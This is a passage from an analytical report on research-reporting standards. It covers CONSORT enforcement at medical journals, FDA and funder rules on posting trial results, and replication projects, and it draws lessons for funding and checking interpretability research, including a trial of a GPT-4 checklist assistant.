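Leading medical journals that endorse CONSORT do not necessarily check that papers follow it, and some have resisted when other people checked. An outcome is whatever a trial measures to judge a treatment, such as deaths within a year. Researchers who measure many outcomes and choose which to report after seeing the results can make a useless treatment look effective. CONSORT therefore asks them to report every outcome they specified beforehand and to declare any changes.

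In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five such journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol, or with its public registry entry if no pre-trial protocol was available. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each paper also included 5.4 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new.

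The team found discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journals a letter about each.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial's outcomes, and no other journal corrected any.

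Some editors rejected the standard itself. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that the journal did not require authors to comply with CONSORT and never had, although CONSORT listed it as an endorser. They also said they lacked space to report every outcome. Goldacre and colleagues pointed out that there had been room in papers for unplanned outcomes. The editors suggested that readers could compare the documents, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

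The editors of *Annals* argued, more convincingly, that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. CONSORT allows such changes if authors declare them, but a vague entry does make it harder to tell what the plan was. Goldacre and colleagues were also reporting on a dispute they had taken part in. In their favour, they published their scoring of every outcome while the project was running, and the feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

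*JAMA*'s editors told the team that they carefully checked for such problems, yet 18% of the primary outcomes in the journal's trials were missing or misreported. An editor's assurance that a journal checks is therefore weak evidence that its published papers are free of these problems. Comparing a form with the manuscript would not have caught the omissions either. The team could find them only because most trials leave a dated public record of the plan, and interpretability research has no general equivalent. If interpretability researchers tried three ablation methods and reported only the one with the most favorable result, an editor would need a registered plan or their experiment logs to notice.

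A more recent review suggests that declaring changes is still unusual. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* (Ivković, Bruchfeld and colleagues, 2025) examined 31 trials of treatments for a group of diseases that inflame blood vessels. The typical paper reported 83% of CONSORT items, but only 3% of papers said whether the outcomes had changed after the trial began. Most of the others may have had no changes to declare, but readers can't be sure, because the item only requires papers to report "any changes". The words "if done" in the item on blinding create the same doubt.

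### Why some checklists worked and others didn't

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing any two leaves more than one possible explanation. Comparing all of them rules some of these out.

| Policy | Who checked | When | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE*, request for a form | Nobody | Submission | 38 | About 3 points higher |
| 46 journals, tailored checklist | No set check | Revision | Varied | 4 points higher, possibly zero |
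| Reminders to peer reviewers | Reviewers, if they chose to | Peer review | 10 | 0.5 and 2.7 points higher |
| *BMJ Open*, expert check | A researcher | Revision | 8 | About 18 points higher |
| Nature journals | Editors | Revision, or earlier | 10 | Papers addressing blinding rose from 6% to 63% |
| Orthodontics journal | An associate editor | Before peer review | 37 | 33 items in every published trial |

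The length of the list does not explain the pattern. Reviewers did little with a reminder of ten items, while the orthodontics journal got nearly complete answers to 37. Long lists may still annoy authors and take editors more time.

The stage of review doesn't explain the difference either, at least after submission. The tailored checklist and the expert's report at *BMJ Open* both reached authors at revision, yet their results were very different. Hopewell and colleagues had recruited only journals that endorsed CONSORT without requiring a completed checklist, so authors at those journals had little reason to expect that anyone would insist on the answers. Help at an earlier stage may have a different effect. Blanco and colleagues cite a trial in which an online tool for writing up results led to a moderate improvement.

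Prestige probably gives editors more power, since authors will do a lot to be published in *Nature*. But the results at *Cell* and the medical journals show that prestige is not enough, and *BMJ Open* achieved a large gain despite being much less selective.

Study design deserves more weight as an explanation for the differing results. Most of the disappointing results come from randomised trials, while the largest gains come from comparisons over time, which can also reflect other changes at a journal. The Nature figures are therefore not a reliable measure of the checklist's effect. Design can't account for the whole difference, though, because the *BMJ Open* trial was randomised and still found a gain several times larger than the other trials did. Its interval is wide, with a gain of only 4 points at the lower end.

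Checking is therefore the best-supported explanation, mainly because authors in both groups at *BMJ Open* had completed the form. It is less clear which part of the check mattered, because authors whose papers were checked received expert attention, specific requests with examples, and a letter from the editor who would decide on their paper. Expertise may not be enough, since Blanco and colleagues also cite a trial in which an extra review by a statistician using reporting guidelines helped less than its designers had expected. A trial could separate these parts by sending every author the same expert comments and telling only half of them that acceptance depended on a full reply.

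## Enforcement by funders and regulators

Journals review a study only after the experiments are over, and authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere. Funders and regulators can act earlier and have stronger sanctions. A funder can ask for a plan before paying, and withhold money until the results are public. A regulator can impose fines, refuse permission to sell a product, or publish the names of violators. Experience in biomedicine suggests that these powers have much less effect when they go unused.

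### Conditions attached to grants

Since 2016, the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, has asked grant applicants to explain how they will make their experiments rigorous. Reviewers consider the answers when they score the application. Researchers can still change the design at this stage, unlike when they fill in a checklist to submit a paper. But an applicant may describe blinded assessment and later drop it, and the grant reviewers will not normally check the paper. A fair test of the policy would compare applications with the papers that came out of them.

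Several large British funders, including the Medical Research Council and Wellcome, expect the researchers they support to follow the ARRIVE guideline when reporting animal experiments. Hair and colleagues note that a British national centre for reducing the use of animals in research coordinated the working group that produced the guideline. A funder's backing adds pressure only if someone reads the papers, and many appear after the funder has paid out most of the grant. If no one reads them, the policy is much like the unchecked form at *PLOS ONE*.

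German funders have called on researchers to post summary results of clinical trials in a public registry. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* found summary results in the registry for fewer than 10% of trials, regardless of completion year or length of follow-up. Researchers preferred journals, but only 41% of 2,892 trials had reported results by either route within two years. These figures don't separate out the trials that the funders paid for, so they are a rough guide to how much the funders' call achieved.

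A binding American rule did better, though not very well. Since 2019, researchers running federally funded trials have had to post a blank copy of a consent form used to enrol participants. According to *Consent Form Reporting on ClinicalTrials.Gov, 2013-2023*, the average yearly share of NIH-funded trials with a form on that registry rose from 13.8%, when posting was voluntary, to 30.5% under the rule. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 6 to 27 percentage points. Some researchers may have used another government website that the rule allows, so true compliance was probably higher. Still, the rate seems low for a disclosure that should take little effort, since the form already exists by the time the rule applies.

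Some funders hold back the last part of a grant until the researchers report their results. If a funder retains 10% of a $400,000 grant, a team that never reports loses $40,000 without the funder having to act. A regulator that wants to fine someone has to establish that the rule applies, send a warning, wait for a reply and then decide to punish. But if the funder accepts any report, a team short of time will send one with little detail.

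### The American law on trial results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires the organisations behind certain clinical trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. It covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices, but not the earliest safety trials. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. The law requires disclosure rather than a reporting checklist for papers, and outsiders can see whether an organisation has complied.

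The penalties look severe. The maximum fine in 2026 is $15,107 a day, according to *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. At that rate, a year of fines would total about $5.5 million. The NIH can also withhold grants from researchers who have failed to report.

Before the FDA can fine an organisation, it sends a private warning called a pre-notice, which gives the organisation 30 days to fix the problem. If the organisation doesn't fix it, the FDA can issue a public notice of noncompliance and allow another 30 days. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices in 13 years by April 2026. By July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight public notices and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo,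 2026) reported two more letters in October.

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the registry. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency, reports in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) that the figure is 21.5% on an independent tracker. The figures differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers, and the FDA may have to go through a trial's files to find out. The FDA also did not disclose what period its analysis covered (King & Spalding, *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results*).

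Many clinical trials that report their results do so late. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cited estimates that about 60% of trials missed the reporting deadline and more than 30% had still not reported. Only 17 of the 40 American universities with the most trials covered by the law had fully complied.

### Did the law itself change behaviour?

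The most striking figures come from trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found results on the registry for all 41 trials subject to the law's requirements, but for only 10 of the 101 that predated them. However, ClinicalTrials.gov did not accept summary results until 2008, so many of the earlier teams could not post theirs when they finished. Companies seeking drug approval also have an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

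Another approach is to compare trials that the law covers with trials that it doesn't. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials of one class of diabetes drugs. Of the 124 that had to post results, 110 (89%) did so. Of the 687 finished trials that did not have to, 26% posted results voluntarily. The study reports this figure as 22% because it divides by all 811 finished trials, including those the law covers. The gap is very large, but the two groups differ in more than their legal duties. For example, companies posted results much more often than other sponsors, and the law may cover a larger share of their trials.

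The 2017 regulations seem to have led more organisations to report results eventually, but not on time. In *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the share of brain cancer trials with results reported within five years rose from 73.6% to 95.3%, but the change in reporting within 12 months was not statistically significant. *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, however, found that the median wait for results fell from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020. Part of that fall may only reflect missing data, because the figures don't yet include recent trials that will take years to report.

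Local effort probably matters too. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers trials completed from 2014 to 2017. At Stanford, the share of trials with results in a registry within two years rose from 3% to 39%, while two other universities showed no significant change. National rules applied to all three, so those rules alone can't explain why only Stanford improved so much.

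| Measure | Without it, or before | With it, or after | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of 2007, trials behind approved drugs | 10% | 100% | Earlier teams often had nowhere to post |
| Legal duty, diabetes drug trials | 26% | 89% | The law covers different kinds of trial |
| Regulations of 2017, brain cancer trials, five years | 73.6% | 95.3% | Other things changed over the same years |
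| Consent form rule | 13.8% | 30.5% | Same, and some forms may be elsewhere |

Each of these comparisons is weaker evidence than the randomised trials of checklists at journals, but together they make it likely that a legal duty raises reporting, even when the government rarely enforces it. They provide much less evidence about the size of the effect.

### Warnings, lists and fines

Direct warnings have a better record than the law alone. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained all the pre-notices sent between 2013 and April 2021. Of the 57 about missing results, more than 90% had prompted recipients to supply the missing information by August 2021. The median response took about three weeks. All three organisations that had received a public notice by then posted their results within a month.

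There was no comparison group, and the FDA chose the recipients of its letters through inspections and complaints rather than at random. But coincidence is unlikely to explain the timing. If one overdue trial in 20 would have posted its results in any three-week period anyway, about three of the 57 trials would have done so, but roughly 25 did. It is less certain that thousands of other organisations would react the same way, especially universities, since most of the letters went to companies.

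Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, found that organisations responded faster to public notices than to private pre-notices. A public notice adds publicity and also brings a fine closer, and the two effects can't be separated in their 32 cases. Organisations that get a public notice have already ignored a private one, which makes the faster response more impressive.

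People disagree about why the letters work. FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. If he is right, the threat in the letters matters more than the reminder. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold think that most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about whose job it is, in which case a reminder would often be enough. A pre-notice contains both a reminder and a threat, so its success is consistent with either explanation.

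The FDA's latest campaign comes closer to a pure reminder. On March 30, 2026, it emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials and asked them to comply voluntarily. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects hundreds of missing results to appear. Christopher Morten, one of Ramachandran's co-authors, worries that the effort may be more symbolic than substantive. The FDA could have resolved much of this disagreement by emailing a random half of the recipients three months before the rest. Without that comparison, it will be hard to tell whether a rise in posting after March came from the emails or from results that were already on their way.

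Unlike private letters, public tracking costs the regulator nothing and covers every sponsor. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that lists overdue trials and ranks their sponsors. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, used the site to press 39 sponsors with many missing results. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some sponsors improved notably, while others stagnated or got worse. This is weak evidence that the pressure worked, because the average change was small and there was no comparison group.

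UAEM had also petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. The FDA agreed to the first request and refused the second, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The letters went online in December 2023. Curtin and colleagues estimated that 23% of results were missing around then, close to the tracker's 21.5% in 2026. The two figures may not use exactly the same method, but comparing them gives no evidence that publishing a few hundred letters greatly improved compliance.

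The FDA has never imposed a fine, so nobody knows what fines would add. Ramachandran and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the NIH, a funder, had also historically declined to take enforcement action. In 2022, a government audit criticised the NIH for failing to ensure that its trials complied. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* reports that the NIH has since sent more than 300 letters to institutions that receive its grants.

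Stronger enforcement would also give organisations more reason to evade the rule. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research in which some teams left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. A tracker that relies on the dates sponsors enter will miss this unless someone also searches for published papers from trials marked as ongoing.

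Regulators can demand research as well as reports. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) that companies completed 86.4% of the studies required or promised at approval and published 88.2% of those. But Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of follow-up studies were behind schedule. Both can be true because a study that finishes late still counts as completed, but the delay matters for patients taking the drug in the meantime.

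### Applying these powers to interpretability grants

The government institutes and philanthropic funders that pay for interpretability research have most of the same powers as medical funders. The best time to use them is before a project starts. For example, a funder could require a comparison with a randomised model and include its cost in the grant, so that the team has the time and money to make it.

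Funders and regulators should word their requirements so that compliance is easy to check. Under the trial law, anyone can see whether and when results were posted to a registry. A funder can check almost as easily whether a team has released its code, its prompts and a dated plan of its main experiments. A requirement to "state your identification assumptions" would be much harder to enforce, for the same reasons that Lin and Liu's coders disagreed. Public code lets others test a conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion is right.

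A dated plan would also help readers notice selective reporting, but researchers on exploratory projects would need the option to change it, since they may not know which component to study until halfway through. The funder could ask for a plan only when the team moves from looking for a mechanism to testing a claim about it.

Interpretability funders can get results replicated more easily than medical funders can. Repeating a clinical trial can take years and require hundreds of patients, whereas the evaluation-awareness experiments described earlier took about 40 hours on one graphics processor. A funder that made 20 grants of $400,000 and reserved 5% of the total for replication would have $400,000, enough for ten replications at $40,000 each. If it chose the ten projects at random after the teams had finished, each team would have a 50% chance that someone else would rerun its work.

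A funder could also hold back the final 10% of each grant until the team published its code and a full list of its experiments, including those that failed. The results should not affect payment. If payment depended on a successful replication, teams would have a reason to choose safe questions and hide weak points in their evidence.

These conditions apply only to researchers who accept the funding. AI companies pay for some of the most prominent interpretability research themselves, so outside funders cannot impose conditions on it. Strict conditions could also drive good applicants to more lenient funders, unless several funders adopted the same conditions.

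## Whether fuller reporting makes findings replicate

The checklist trials described so far measured how much papers report. Hair and colleagues, for example, scored manuscripts and timed the editorial process at *PLOS ONE*, but did not repeat any of the experiments. A checklist could improve reporting in such a trial without reducing the number of wrong findings published. The evidence on whether fuller reporting makes findings sounder is indirect and comes mostly from projects that tried to repeat published work.

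Fuller reporting could help other people repeat a study and find its errors. It could also make the original finding more likely to be right, for instance if authors who have to report whether they used blinding decide to use it. Suppose 100 papers report one finding each, half of the findings are wrong, and missing details prevent anyone from repeating more than 20 of the studies. Even if every repeat is accurate, repeats will expose only about 10 of the 50 wrong findings. If all 100 papers were complete, repeats could expose all 50, but half of the findings would still have been wrong when published. There is good evidence that fuller reporting helps others repeat a study, but very little that it makes the original finding more likely to be right.

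### Whether others can repeat the work

Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and the results depend on how researchers process the raw measurements. In 2001 biologists published a reporting standard called MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), which Lan and colleagues cite as a precedent for interpretability. Researchers who follow it provide information including the raw data, the processed data behind their conclusions and a description of the samples. According to the FGED Society, which is responsible for the standard, this information should let others interpret the results unambiguously and potentially reproduce them. Brazma reported in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (2009) that most scientific journals had made MIAME a condition of publication. The Nature journals did so in 2002 and also told authors to deposit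 their data in a public repository, according to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*, a review of asthma research.

The requirement did not make the analyses reproducible. *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues, 2009) examined 18 articles that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce one table or figure from each article. They reproduced two, reproduced six partially or with discrepancies, and could not reproduce ten. They failed mainly because they could not get the data. Most discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or its processing.

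Most of these problems concerned information that MIAME already required. The study is therefore weak evidence about what happens when authors follow a standard, though it is stronger evidence about what happens when a journal requires one without enforcing it. It also did not compare these articles with ones from before 2002, which may have been even harder to reproduce.

Data sharing did become more common in the years after MIAME. Piwowar (2011), in *Who Shares?*, searched two main repositories for data from 11,603 microarray articles. The share of articles with data there rose from less than 5% in 2001 to 30–35% in 2007–2009. Allowing for datasets that the search missed, Piwowar estimated that about 45% of the recent studies had made their data public. By that estimate, more than half still had no public data, even though the field had a well-known standard and free repositories.

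The psychology journal *Cognition* got better results with a mandate. In March 2015, it began requiring authors to make their data public in a reusable form before publication. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) examined 591 articles from before and after the change. The share with a statement that the data were available rose from 25% to 78%. Some of the files were incomplete or impossible to understand, but the share of all articles with usable data still rose from 6% to 49%. Sharing had already been increasing, and a new editor arrived at the same time as the policy. However, the share of articles with a statement jumped when the policy took effect, so the policy probably caused much of the gain.

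Hardwicke and colleagues then tried to reproduce 1,324 numbers from 35 articles with usable data. Their results were within 10% of the published figure for all but 64. They reproduced every number in 11 articles without help, and in another 11 after contacting the authors. In the remaining 13, at least one number did not match even with the authors' help. None of the mismatches clearly undermined an article's conclusions. The mandate let outsiders find discrepancies in more than a third of the articles, but reanalysing the same data could not show whether the psychological effects would appear in new participants.

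The details that papers leave out are often about what happened before the main analysis. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes attempts to reproduce 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. The teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, because they also had to work out how the original researchers had cleaned the data, excluded participants and constructed variables. A journal that asks only for the final dataset would miss all of these choices.

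Repeating a laboratory experiment takes even more information than repeating an analysis. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that none was described fully enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors. In the worst cases, a paper omitted the number of cells injected into each mouse or the days of measurement. Data were public for only four experiments, and the team obtained no data for 131, even after writing to the authors.

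Some authors went out of their way to help. One group supplied its raw data, its tumour cells and a detailed protocol, along with the results of an additional test that it had left out because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures. But for 32% of the experiments, the authors did not reply or were no help. If a checklist puts the details in the paper, replicators don't have to rely on the authors being willing to help or still having the records years later.

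The project completed 50 experiments. It gave up on 106 before publishing a protocol and on another 37 afterwards. Better reporting would have saved only some of the abandoned experiments, because the team also struggled to obtain materials and had problems in the laboratory. Once the work began, 67% of the protocols needed changes, even though peer reviewers had approved them, and the team could make only 41% of those changes.

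### Whether better-reported findings are more often right

The experiments that the cancer project did complete mostly gave much weaker results than the originals. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared 158 effects. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85% smaller. If the original results had been accurate, about 87% of the positive effects that the researchers could test should have been statistically significant again, but only 43% were.

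Errington and colleagues checked whether replication was more likely when the original authors had answered questions well or shared their materials. They found no consistent link. This is only a rough test of reporting, because it concerns what authors supplied on request, not what they had published. All the papers lacked important details, so the researchers could not compare complete papers with incomplete ones.

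The project's researchers also wanted to know whether findings replicated more often when the original experiments had used blinding or random assignment, but the original papers included too little information about either. Of the 15 animal experiments in the analysis, one was described as using random assignment and none as using blinding. Fuller reporting would have let the researchers test which precautions matter, even if it had not improved any of the experiments.

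Animal studies that don't report measures against bias tend to find larger effects, according to earlier research cited by Hair and colleagues. A likely explanation is that many of the researchers who didn't report blinding hadn't used it, and their expectations influenced what they recorded. If so, reporting the lack of blinding would not make the estimate more accurate.

The best direct comparison of reporting and reproducibility comes from the REPEAT project, which examined studies that use insurance claims and health records to assess medical treatments. In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the databases used in 150 published studies, working from the published descriptions of the methods without looking at the results. They also scored the reporting in these papers and 100 others. Only three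 of the 250 described every major part of the method in enough detail to avoid guesswork.

Although the team had to guess at missing details, the reproduced effects were usually close to the originals. The correlation between them was 0.85, and the typical ratio was 1.0. The ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1 for half of the studies, but ranged from 0.3 to 2.1 overall. Studies that clearly reported any particular detail were not noticeably easier to reproduce than studies that left it out. Perhaps the team often guessed correctly, or many of the missing details made little difference. The researchers tested omissions only one at a time, so several together could still matter.

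A single omission can make a result hard to reproduce. One study of breast cancer patients used a modified version of a standard score for other illnesses, and reported that 97% of patients scored zero. The REPEAT team got 12% with the standard version, because that version counts cancer itself as an illness. When the team removed cancer from the score, the figure rose to 74%, still short of the original 97%. A sentence in the paper explaining the modification might have resolved the difference.

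The team examined its ten worst mismatches and attributed them partly to incomplete reporting. But nearly all the papers left out details, including those whose results the team reproduced closely, so missing details can't be the whole explanation. Changes to the databases also contributed.

Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues add that clear reporting allowed them to reproduce some badly designed studies closely, including their flaws. Reusing the same data tends to preserve such errors, along with any luck in the original sample. In REPEAT, the reproduced effect was closer to zero than the original about half the time, as expected if there were no systematic exaggeration to uncover. In the cancer project, which collected new data, 92% of the repeated effects were smaller than the originals. The two fields differ in many ways, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a successful rerun as evidence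 that a finding will replicate.

Recent replication projects in other fields have also found that many results shrink or disappear. The SCORE project repeated tests of 274 positive claims from the social and behavioural sciences. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 151 of them (55%) gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. Dolan (2026) reported in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* that the effects were on average less than half as large as the originals. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of laboratories that published its results in 2025, judged 47 biomedical experiments by five criteria, which gave success rates from 15% to 45%.

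Effects normally shrink somewhat when researchers repeat only positive results, because a result is more likely to be positive if chance has inflated it. These projects therefore don't show that half of the original claims were false. They also don't show what reporting contributed, because they weren't designed to compare well-reported papers with poorly reported ones. They are more useful for judging how hard that comparison would be.

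One difficulty is deciding what counts as a successful replication. The SCORE paper applied thirteen methods of judging success, which gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Evaluation of replication success* and found that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information for a firm verdict. Anyone judging a checklist by replication would have to choose the criterion in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever of the thirteen made the checklist look best.

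A trial would also have to be large. Suppose that half of findings replicate without a checklist and 60% replicate with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 390 findings in each group, or nearly three times as many across both groups as SCORE tested. If the checklist raised the rate to 70%, about 93 in each group would be enough, but a gain that large seems unlikely when forms that nobody checks barely change the papers themselves.

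A more modest test could use the Nature journals, which published 35 of the 53 papers in the cancer project, all before they introduced their checklist in 2013. Researchers could repeat experiments from later papers in the same journals and compare the results with the project's, although other changes in cancer research would complicate the comparison. The test would also be slow, since the project took until 2020 to complete its 50 experiments.

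### Rules that constrain the research

Trial registration is partly a reporting rule and partly a conduct standard. It only requires researchers to disclose their main outcome, but they must do so before they have any results, so they can't quietly switch to a better-looking outcome later. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published afterwards.

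Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. Without registration, researchers might have presented that outcome as the main one in some of these trials. Registration therefore plausibly caused part of the fall, but the comparison cannot show how much. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over the same decades, which made a further benefit from new treatments harder to show, and researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative explanation, that later trials more often compared a new treatment with an existing one instead of a placebo.

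Fewer positive results also do not necessarily mean more correct ones, since a trial can miss a real benefit. This is less of a worry here because the trials were large. Registration works only if somebody compares the paper with the registered plan. Goldacre's team found that leading journals were still publishing trials with missing or undeclared outcomes 15 years after the registry opened.

Conduct standards in genetics went further. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers studied "candidate genes", chosen for a plausible biological link to a disease. They typically used small samples and accepted a result if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Many of the findings later failed to replicate. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression* (Border, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) tested 18 well-studied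 candidate genes for depression in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. As a group, these genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes.

A made-up example shows why better reporting would not have prevented this. Suppose 1,000 teams each test one gene, and 10 of the genes affect the disease. If a study detects a real effect 80% of the time, 8 of those 10 teams will get a positive result. About 50 of the other 990 will also get one by chance. Only 14% of the positive findings are true, even if all 1,000 teams describe their methods perfectly. If every team with a positive result has to repeat the test on a new sample before publishing, about 6 true findings and 2 or 3 false ones remain, and the true share rises to 72%.

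Authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper, so it does not reach teams that never submit their negative results. A reporting rule could have helped readers if it had got those teams to publish too.

Geneticists largely replaced candidate-gene studies with scans of the whole genome. They adopted a much stricter threshold, accepting a result only if chance would produce it less than 5 times in 100 million, which is roughly 5% divided by a million separate tests. Leading journals also expected authors to confirm their findings in a second sample. Results from these scans have replicated far more often. Much larger studies, made possible by cheaper technology and pooled data, also contributed to this improvement. In studies of only a few hundred participants, the strict threshold would have eliminated most false findings and nearly all the true ones.

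Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they search through many features. The largest autoencoder in Leask and colleagues' study had 98,304. If none of them were related to a particular concept, and a researcher tested each one at the 5% level, about 4,900 would still appear to be related to it. A report that describes only the best match could be accurate in every detail and still be misleading. A checklist item on the number of features searched would alert readers to the risk. Requiring researchers to pick the feature on one set of prompts and confirm it on another would remove most false matches before publication, though it would not fix a bias that both sets share, such as an exam layout in all the prompts.

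### Repeating interpretability experiments

Many of the obstacles that stopped the cancer project are much smaller in interpretability. A biologist may need a particular strain of mouse and months of laboratory work, while anyone can download an exact copy of an open model and start within the hour. Lan and colleagues point out that interpretability needs fewer resources than other fields, and mention Second Look Research, which aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. Releasing code and prompts is therefore more likely to lead someone to repeat a study than similar disclosure would be in medicine.

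In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the published code and data from 4,452 packages. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy need not affect an article's conclusions, but a search on this scale was possible only because the journals had collected the code and data.

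Disclosure is less useful when outsiders don't have access to the model's weights. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so however fully the company describes its methods, other researchers cannot patch the model's activations to check how it works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They can look for a similar mechanism in an open model, but if they don't find one, the original claim could still be true of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

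Even with an open model, rerunning the original code on the same prompts is a limited test. A second team would learn more by writing its own code from the paper's description, as the REPEAT team did, and then trying new prompts. Rewriting the code could reveal a bug or an unstated choice, and trying new prompts could reveal that the result depends on the original ones.

The experience at *Psychological Science* suggests that authors should also release whatever they used to produce the final dataset. Interpretability researchers often discard prompts that the model gets wrong before looking for a circuit. If they publish only the prompts they kept, others can reproduce the faithfulness score but can't see how much of the model's behaviour the circuit leaves out. The filtering script would show this and takes no extra work to share.

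It can also be unclear what a failed replication means. A medical trial usually enrols a sample of patients to learn about a wider group, while an interpretability paper may study one model and make no claim about others. If a circuit found in GPT-2 small is missing from a second model, the original finding may still be correct. For attention heads like those in Trott's study, a replication could succeed or fail depending on whether it tested when the heads appear or where they appear. A reporting item could make replication more informative here by having authors state which models, prompts and training runs they expect the claim to cover.

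Computing costs may be low enough to test a checklist's effect on replication directly. If each repeat took 40 hours on one graphics processor, as the evaluation-awareness experiments did, a trial with 780 findings would need 31,200 hours, or about $94,000 at $3 an hour. People's time would cost far more, since a week of work on each finding would add up to 15 years. Researchers would also need to receive the checklist before they designed their experiments, perhaps when a funder awards the grants.

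## Checking papers with AI systems

At *BMJ Open*, an expert's check clearly improved reporting but took 87 minutes per manuscript. A large conference would struggle to do this for every paper. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report in *The Story is Not the Science* that NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 1,420 in 2013. Checking all the 2025 submissions at 87 minutes each would take about 31,000 hours, or 15 years of one person's full-time work. AI systems could do much of this reading. They could also run the researchers' code, which human reviewers seldom have time to do.

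### Comparing the answers with the paper

In 2024 NeurIPS asked authors 15 checklist questions, which they answered with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that authors could try on their answers before submitting. The assistant sent each question separately to OpenAI's GPT-4, with the author's answer and the text of the paper, and prompted it to point out discrepancies and suggest improvements. The assistant then marked each answer "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement", and only the authors saw the results.

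Authors used the assistant 234 times. Of the 63 who completed surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something, although they had expected more from it. Among the 52 responses that described problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. In one case, it assumed that a study involved human subjects because the paper discussed interpretability.

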